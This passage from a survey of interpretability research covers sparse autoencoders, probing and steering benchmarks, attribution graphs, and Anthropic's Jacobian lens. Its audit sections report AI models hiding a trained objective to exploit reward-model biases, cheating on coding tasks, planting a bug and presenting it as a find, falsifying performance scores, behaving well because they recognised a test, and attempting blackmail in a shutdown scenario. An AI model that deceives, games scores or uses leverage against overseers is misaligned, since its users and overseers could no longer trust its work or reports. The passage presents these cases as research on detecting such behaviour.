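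The team also pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used those that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, this SAE had far fewer unstable features and reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. This is good evidence that researchers can make features more consistent without losing much reconstruction accuracy, although they have to train several SAEs first. SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes, so researchers need to test consistency separately.

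### When only one dictionary fits

Mathematicians had studied when a sparse description is unique long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Suppose every activation is a weighted sum of at most k dictionary items. If every set of 2k items is linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, no activation has two such descriptions. If one did, subtracting one description from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k items, with nonzero weights, that equals zero, which linear independence rules out.

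In the earlier example, any two of the three items are independent, so a description with one item is unique. If we allow two items, (3, 4) has more than one description. Other theorems give conditions under which the dictionary itself is unique, apart from the order and scale of its items. They require varied data and an exact fit.

Even if only one dictionary fits exactly, training may not find it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Any 100 such directions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so the condition for unique descriptions is easily met. They also gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity.

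When all 3,200 true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 despite explaining 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a design called Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, almost all among the most frequent. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not reflect the difference in recovery.

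The independence condition can also fail. Suppose several features lie in the same plane. One run might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might learn directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can reconstruct any point in the plane from at most two of its directions, but no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so none would count as shared.

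Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they covered much the same region in every run. Some of the disagreement between seeds therefore probably comes from describing the same region differently, though the team does not claim that this explains all of it.

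### Random networks and frozen dictionaries

An SAE produces too many features to label by hand, so researchers usually have language models describe them and score the descriptions, as they do for neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked these scores against a null model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of those models with random weights.

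In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. They overlapped for the largest model and differed more for the smallest. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly differed between trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input for each word with new random noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

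The control supports the first section's explanation that random networks still pass on much of their input. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "bridge" in a random network, and the description "the word bridge" will be accurate. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few in the random copies. The SAEs may well have found something more abstract in the trained models, but the standard scores did not measure it.

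Consistency across seeds is a better test than scoring automatic descriptions, because it detects a failure that the descriptions miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the large group of stable features collapsed, even though the descriptions could still score highly.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. On Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These baselines scored close to ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts inside the model.

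The version whose directions could move came closest to ordinary SAEs in reconstruction and editing, but its directions were only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still let training determine up to 36% of its squared length. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions explained only 58–60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE and 79% for the version that could move. Fully frozen decoders also did worse at editing, but they matched ordinary SAEs at probing in some settings. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

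### Probing with and without an SAE

A good dictionary should make some practical task easier. One such task could be probing, since a probe that uses a few meaningful features might need less data than one that uses thousands of raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared it with probes trained on the raw activations using five standard methods, including logistic regression.

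The team simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, then tested whether adding SAE probes to those methods improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce (as few as two) or when one class was rare.

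In two other settings, the team compared an SAE probe with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage when some training labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with a score of 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. The score dropped to 0.64 when the team translated the text into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

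An earlier study by Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study combined information from every word piece in a passage, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last one. When they gave SAE probes the whole passage, the share of tasks on which these probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the rival probes a good way to use the whole passage, the share fell to 8.7%. The team's blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared in this way once the team found a strong baseline.

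In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts were of a different kind from the training data, and the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. According to a set of notes on this work, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the test prompts contained new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and the probes were nearly perfect. If so, SAEs had little room to beat the probes on this task, but they still failed to match them.

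### Detecting and steering

The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration suggested another use for SAEs, steering a model by raising a feature's activation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from existing labels of SAE features. The methods that learn from examples used 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

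In the detection task, a method had to recognise passages that contained the concept. In the steering task, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Averages over the layers were:

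| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

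Difference in means, about the simplest method possible, beat SAEs on both tasks. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

Bad labels caused much of the SAEs' poor detection score, since choosing the feature with examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. However, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Choosing a feature that detected the concept well did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept well may still be poor for steering.

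Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their paper *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal. They labelled SAE features with the tags that users had given their Stack Exchange posts. They kept the features that best matched a tag and had a measurable effect on the model's output, then tuned the strength of each separately. These features nearly matched LoRA's score on AxBench but remained below prompting.

This weakens the conclusion that SAE features are bad at steering, because the right features can do it fairly well. But the method needs labelled data, so it gives up the main convenience of SAEs. It also keeps at most the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each run, which may not include the concept someone wants to steer towards.

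### Searching for unknown concepts

Probes and difference in means work only if someone has already named the concept and collected examples of it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs do not have this limitation. A researcher can train an SAE without labels, read the descriptions of its active features and perhaps notice something unexpected.

Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that repeatedly marked sentences as ungrammatical when a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences labelled them grammatical. Most of these sentences were in fact ungrammatical. In a dataset of human and AI writing, the researchers found that a feature that responded mostly to punctuation could distinguish the two, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

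The team then found that an ordinary probe could have revealed both problems. For the second, they ran the probe on 2.8 million word pieces of other text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs still had some advantages. The SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences. An SAE also separates the information into many features that researchers can inspect one by one, while a probe gives a single direction for the whole task.

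Both datasets already had labels for the ordinary probe to learn from, so they don't test the case where nobody knows what to look for. Gaps in an SAE's dictionary matter more in that case, because a rare, unexpected behaviour may depend on features that the SAE missed. In the artificial data, most designs recovered little beyond the most frequent features. Training several SAEs would fill some gaps. In GPT-2, many of the features that changed between seeds concerned fragments of words, so counting those gaps may overstate how serious they are.

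A better test would give researchers a model with an unusual property they don't know about, and compare how often they find it with SAEs and with other tools. AI companies have begun to use SAEs for this kind of search when they audit their own models.

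## Findings on AI companies' own models

When two teams disagree about a circuit in GPT-2, a third team can download the model and find out why. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with Claude, because outsiders can prompt it but can't see its weights or activations. This means they can't change the ablation or add a null model. They can only check whether the published controls support the conclusions, and try the same method on an open model. If the method works there, that supports the method but does not confirm the figures for Claude, and if it fails, the reason may be that the open model works differently.

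### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described Anthropic's method for tracing how a model arrives at one particular output. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a version of the transcoders described in the section on superposition. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitation of that layer of neurons and every later one:

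ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

The vector a_k contains the activations of the features at layer k, the matrices W contain weights, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the output of the neurons in layer ℓ. The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Swapping these features in for the neurons gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction for the next word piece matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the team kept only those the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement is a poor guide to the original at that level of agreement.

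The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt. It freezes the attention weights at their values on that prompt and adds back whatever the features failed to reproduce. The local model's output then matches the original model's exactly, but this is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

An attribution graph shows how features in the local model affect one another. Each arrow's value is the activation of the first feature times the weight that connects it to the second. If features with activations of 4 and 2 feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the arrows have values of 2 and −0.5, and the third feature receives 1.5. A full graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the features and other nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but the pruned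 graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features that promote the word's first letter, and they meet at features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method can't explain because it freezes attention.

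The researchers check a graph by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations. This is better evidence than the exact match, but the team that built the graphs also ran the tests.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Willison, 2025) highlights the finding that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) cites the result that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer. Asking Claude how it works is therefore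 no substitute for examining its internals.

Ameisen and colleagues published guidance on training transcoders, cost estimates for open models, and the code for their graph viewer. Outsiders can therefore build graphs of models they can inspect, although some transcoder features may change with the training seed.

### Reading words from the middle of a model

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.), which describes a method that needs no learned dictionary. The researchers look for activations that would make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

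Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is based on a table of slopes called a Jacobian. The table records how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The team averages these tables over 1,000 prompts and over positions in the text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

word scores = W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and W_U is the table that converts the final layer into a score for each word piece. The highest-scoring word pieces are the lens's readout.

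Because the lens averages effects across contexts, it can miss a pattern whose effects cancel out. Suppose adding a little of some activation pattern changes the later score for "spider" with a slope of 3 in one context and 1 in another. The average is 2, so the lens connects the pattern with "spider". If the slopes are 3 and −3, the average is zero and the lens misses the pattern, despite its strong effect in both contexts.

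The method gives one direction for each word piece in the vocabulary. There are more of these directions than numbers in the residual stream, so without a limit on how many are combined, they could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space part of the activations never accounts for more than 10% of their variance. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they just show the next word. The interesting layers lie between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

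### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appears in the middle-layer readouts, though not in the prompt or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "ant" may already contain some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To test this, the team also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the answer.

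A similar experiment tested planning in rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was in the readout before the second line began. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

These experiments show that the J-space can affect answers, but other parts of the activations might do so equally well. To compare them, the team found a direction for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part was small, at about 6–7% of the variance in the first test below and 10–15% in the second. The figures are the share of swaps that worked:

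| Test | J-lens directions | Part inside J-space | Remainder | Remainder, with J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item you are thinking of | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The first test counted a success when the new item reached the model's top five outputs, while the second required the new answer to rank first. The first result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions that make the model say words. The second is stronger evidence, because the model never says the swapped concept. The last column suggests that even the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

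Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage made it say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when Claude wrote out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to hold them internally.

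Swaps were less reliable when the team tested whether many different computations could use the same direction. The team replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in prompts about, for example, a country's capital, language or continent. Of 192 swaps, 76 gave the intended answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

### The workspace interpretation

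The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the workspace in language models to thoughts that people can describe, control and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

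Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the finding. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call it a landmark but list several differences between Claude and the brain. For instance, the brain sustains information through feedback loops, which language models largely lack. In the same collection of comments, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness note that the theory assumes separate modules, which Anthropic did not show in Claude. They consider the case for a workspace inconclusive. Hugging Face's *J-Space* adds that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

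The J-lens may also favour workspace-like directions because of how it works. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show mathematically that it favours what they call coherent features, directions along which small changes grow strongly and consistently. When they varied the features' coherence in artificial tasks, the lens responded as predicted. They leave open whether such features form a workspace. But if averaging removes directions whose effects vary with context, it is less surprising that the remaining directions are useful in many contexts. This bias doesn't explain why removing those directions damages two-step reasoning so much more than classification.

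### A partial replication on an open model

The most informative outside check is in the same collection of commentaries. Neel Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, received an advance draft and tried the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda works for a rival company, Google DeepMind, but Anthropic invited the commentary. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
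|---|---|
| Change the item the model says it is thinking of | Weak but positive effect |
| Find a distinct band of middle layers | Similar, but less clear |
| Hold a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Read and swap concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Swap the middle step of a two-step question | Weak, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Find planned rhymes | Failed |
| Find intermediate steps in arithmetic | Failed |

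Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. That seems right for the claim that the lens can find meaningful, unspoken concepts in another model, but the evidence about reasoning is weaker. Comparing the two kinds of swap helped rule out the explanation that the middle step's direction merely includes the answer in Claude, but not in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. The rhyme and arithmetic results failed to replicate, plausibly because of mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities. These were among the Claude results that Nanda found most convincing, but so far only Anthropic's experiments support them.

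Further checks shouldn't need much computing power. The J-lens doesn't involve training a second network, so it avoids the SAE problem of different seeds giving different dictionaries. In Anthropic's comparison, 10 prompts worked almost as well as 1,000, and Nanda's group used 25. On an open model with 397 billion weights, building a lens from four prompts took about an hour on eight large processors.

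The Qwen work also shows how much the readout depends on the vocabulary. Each J-lens direction stands for a single word piece, so the lens can show "prompt" and "injection" but has no direction for "prompt injection". Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese word pieces that express whole phrases. One that means "what does it mean" appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry. Pushing the activations away from the directions for this and three similar word pieces made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun, though removing those directions had little effect. Nanda describes this finding as preliminary. Claude may represent similar ideas that the lens can't show.

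Other researchers have started using the lens on open models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied it to versions of Olmo-3-7B to study how they carry digits in addition. The paper describes the readouts as descriptive, not as evidence that the model uses the information in them.

### Audits with a known answer

A company that audits its own model usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective that they already knew. They taught it that reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, had certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide this from users. The researchers then tested whether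 teams could discover the objective, either with black-box access, seeing only what the model writes, or with white-box access to its internals. This is the kind of blind test proposed at the end of the last section.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and an older lens that skips the Jacobian didn't show them in the original model. Nanda was very impressed, because discovering the objective had taken many researchers a while.

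But the team already knew the secret when it identified two top words that described it, so the test was not blind. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have had to notice those two among other top words that were mostly ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant". Nanda adds that artificial training can make a model focus on its special topic more than a naturally misaligned model would.

Another test used a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks, first with documents that described the cheating and then with practice. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were common in this model's J-lens readouts and almost absent from those of a normal model. These words were already common after the model had been trained on the documents, before it had practised any cheating. The readouts may therefore reflect what the model had learned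 about cheating rather than an intention to cheat.

### Interpretability in pre-release audits

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model, discusses a test in which an auditor gave the model false search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 ignored the results and reported invented progress. Its answer didn't explain why, but the J-lens readouts included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This suggests that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation from the answer alone. The readouts make it plausible, but they don't prove that the model left out the results because it suspected them.

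Gurnee and colleagues also examined cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false numbers. The behaviour was visible without the readouts in both cases, but the readouts suggest that the model represented it as deceptive.

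An audit can also mislead if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" alongside "leverage". Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional". The model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%).

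They conclude that recognising the test was one reason Claude behaved well, but not the only one, since it still refused in most runs. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but raises the simpler possibility that removing these directions may just stop Claude from writing words like "test", which would change its later reasoning because that reasoning follows from what it has already written. Blocking those words in the output without editing the activations would be one way to tell the two explanations apart.

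Anthropic also used the lens to change behaviour, training Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The theory predicts that this training will change what the model represents internally even when nobody interrupts. In tests where an earlier agent had fabricated a software bug, training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing J-lens directions for ethical words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. This successful prediction supports the theory, although Nanda points out that other theories could have suggested the same training.

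Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model. A model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the J-space, just as Claude continued a Spanish passage after the swap, and a plan may involve concepts with no single-word name. They also gave the lens to an automated auditor. By Nanda's reading, the lens did moderately better than SAEs in some settings but was much worse at finding some problems, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Nanda would use the lens to generate hypotheses, but expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

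## Why researchers see a critical juncture, and what they propose

Anthropic already uses interpretability tools to audit models before release, although Nanda expects the newest of these tools to miss important things. Researchers think the field needs to change course soon, partly because people are relying on tools that nobody has fully tested, new methods appear faster than results accumulate, and models change faster than anyone can explain them.

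### Three reasons for urgency

The survey of 617 papers described in the first section found that most proposed a new method. Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Together these people named 40 different methods. Twenty-four of them had used feature attribution, in 16 different versions. They could give several answers to most questions:

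| Answer | People (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 16 |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 10 |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 15 |
| Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful | 26 |

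Most people found the explanations helpful, yet nearly half didn't know how to check them. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The sample is also small. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a retrospective by one of the team, Srinivas (2026) is not sure whether anyone can now use these tools to do something that was hard before. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) similarly complain in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that computer vision researchers have built and compared many methods but have rarely used them to find out whether newer models are easier to interpret than older ones.

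The argument about speed is most closely associated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which is that of large models reasoning at length and acting in complex environments. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out that many mechanistic studies still examine the prediction of a single word piece. Explaining why GPT-2 writes "Mary" instead of "John" is much simpler than explaining why an agent planted a bug after an hour of work.

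But faster progress in AI also helps interpretability. Researchers can now study models that recognise when someone is testing them, which models rarely did before 2025.

The third reason concerns law as well as safety. The EU's AI Act sets explanation requirements for high-risk systems, and EU data-protection law restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people. A regulator might also want proof that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes this problem as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. Legal demand for interpretability still lies mostly in the future, since only three of the 34 people surveyed mentioned regulatory compliance as a goal.

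People who agree that the field is at a critical juncture can still disagree about what it should do next, because these reasons call for different remedies. If there are too many methods, researchers should stop adding more and test the ones they have. If models are changing too fast, a careful ten-year programme may finish too late.

### Separate communities and weak rewards

The gap has partly social causes. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe a divide between language-model researchers who came out of natural-language processing and a group that formed in parallel under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They found four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest requires a claim about cause and effect inside the model, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two refer to people, either the newer movement or the whole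 field. A probing study can therefore be mechanistic by one definition but not another, and readers may expect different evidence from it.

Both groups also differ from researchers in human-computer interaction, who more often test explanations on users. Only 11% of the machine-learning papers in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues included a user study, while 56% claimed to have evaluated faithfulness.

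The groups overlap. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, and Saphra and Wiegreffe later joined colleagues from several universities and Google DeepMind to write *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. That paper emphasizes incentives more. A conference can accept a paper on a new method that hasn't been shown to be useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve on established benchmarks, but interpretability has few agreed ones, and authors often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods.

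Organisers have tried to encourage applied work, with limited success. Srinivas and others ran a 2023 workshop on explainable AI in use and asked for papers on applications, but received few. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew a complaint from at least one reviewer about a lack of actionable results. The researchers who submitted this work had chosen a workshop on that subject, so a shortage of places to publish is probably not the only problem.

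### Worst cases and typical cases

*Reliable interpretability requires integration of complexity-theoretic and experimental efforts*, the position paper that gave this inquiry its starting claim, proposes two research paths that inform each other. On the computational path, researchers state an interpretability question as a precise computational problem and use parameterized complexity to find which features of a network, such as its depth, would make the problem easy if they stayed small. On the algorithmic path, researchers design heuristics and run parametric experiments, varying one such feature at a time to measure how well the heuristics perform.

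Suppose a circuit search works on some networks and fails on others. An experimenter could build networks of the same depth and width but with one, two, four or eight backup pathways, and record the search's errors. If the errors increased with the number of backups, a theorist could try to prove that the search is reliable whenever a network has few backups. If the theorist proved instead that having few backups doesn't make the problem easy, the experimenter would know to look for another feature to explain the successes.

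The best argument for this plan is that theory and benchmarks each supply what the other lacks. A hardness theorem may concern networks that training never produces, and a benchmark score does not show when the method will fail. The position paper calls for methods that perform adequately and an understanding of the conditions under which they do.

An earlier version of the paper called the combination "so far unexplored", but the later version presents it as a complement to existing efforts. The later wording is fairer, because Hadad and colleagues have already combined theorems about circuits with experiments, though only on small networks.

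The main difficulty is choosing the right features. Circuit search stays hard even when depth, circuit size and several other obvious quantities are small. If trained networks are easier to search than the worst case, it may be because of something training does to them, which we can't identify from a theory of computation alone.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want to study training itself. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They point to five kinds of progress:

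- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep networks without nonlinear functions.
- Other networks become simpler in a limit, for example as their width goes to infinity.
- Simple laws predict some overall quantities, such as how performance improves with scale.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some training settings, which lets engineers tune them on a small model and transfer them to a large one.
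- Different models often learn similar representations.

The case for optimism is that researchers know the equations that update the weights and can record every weight and activation at every step of training, which a biologist studying a brain cannot do. Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, and they compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Modular addition is a small example of how the two fields could work together. Researchers found frequencies in trained networks, and theorists later explained where they come from.

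Learning mechanics aims to predict average behavior accurately, not to give worst-case guarantees, so it differs sharply from the position paper's theorems. Averages are useful for planning a training run, but someone whose loan application a model rejected wants to know about her own case, and an auditor may be looking for a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory should leave out detail, that it will probably break down in many small or handcrafted networks, and that theory currently plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. Their proposal could give interpretability better assumptions about what training produces, but it would not replace the study of particular models.

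### Definitions and evaluation before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to spend less effort on new methods and more on defining explanations, specifying their properties, evaluating them and connecting them to real decisions. They don't call for a pause on new methods. They also exempt research on model internals that mainly seeks scientific understanding, so some of the work in earlier sections falls outside their criticism.

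Their example of a good definition is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest feasible change to the input that would alter the decision. "You would have got the loan with 5 thousand more in income" is easy to test, because anyone with access to the model can enter the higher income and look for a smaller change that also works. A correct counterfactual can still be useless, for instance if the applicant would have to be younger, so a definition must state what the explanation is for. Sparse autoencoders have no comparable definition. Researchers must choose how sparse the autoencoder should be, but nobody has explained what that choice means for the explanation.

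Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a similar discipline for evaluation. Researchers often assume that a sparse or stable explanation is better, and the proposal is to treat this as a hypothesis about a particular task. A team could test, for example, whether doctors catch more of a model's errors when its explanations are shorter. If they do, the team can measure length instead of running more trials with doctors, but only for that task.

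Moshkovitz and colleagues' best argument is that interpretability lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had. They use it to answer a possible objection, that methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Deep learning's predictions kept improving on shared benchmarks even when nobody could explain why. Without such a signal, more interpretability methods will probably add to the confusion.

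Srinivas hopes that interpretability will one day have an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that computer-vision researchers used to measure their progress. Those researchers agreed on a task without first agreeing on a definition of vision, so the example supports the case for better tests more than the case for definitions. Foundational work may also take years, and a rough method could still help someone find a bug in the meantime. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that quick methods can bring quick insights but expect shared principles to achieve more in the long run.

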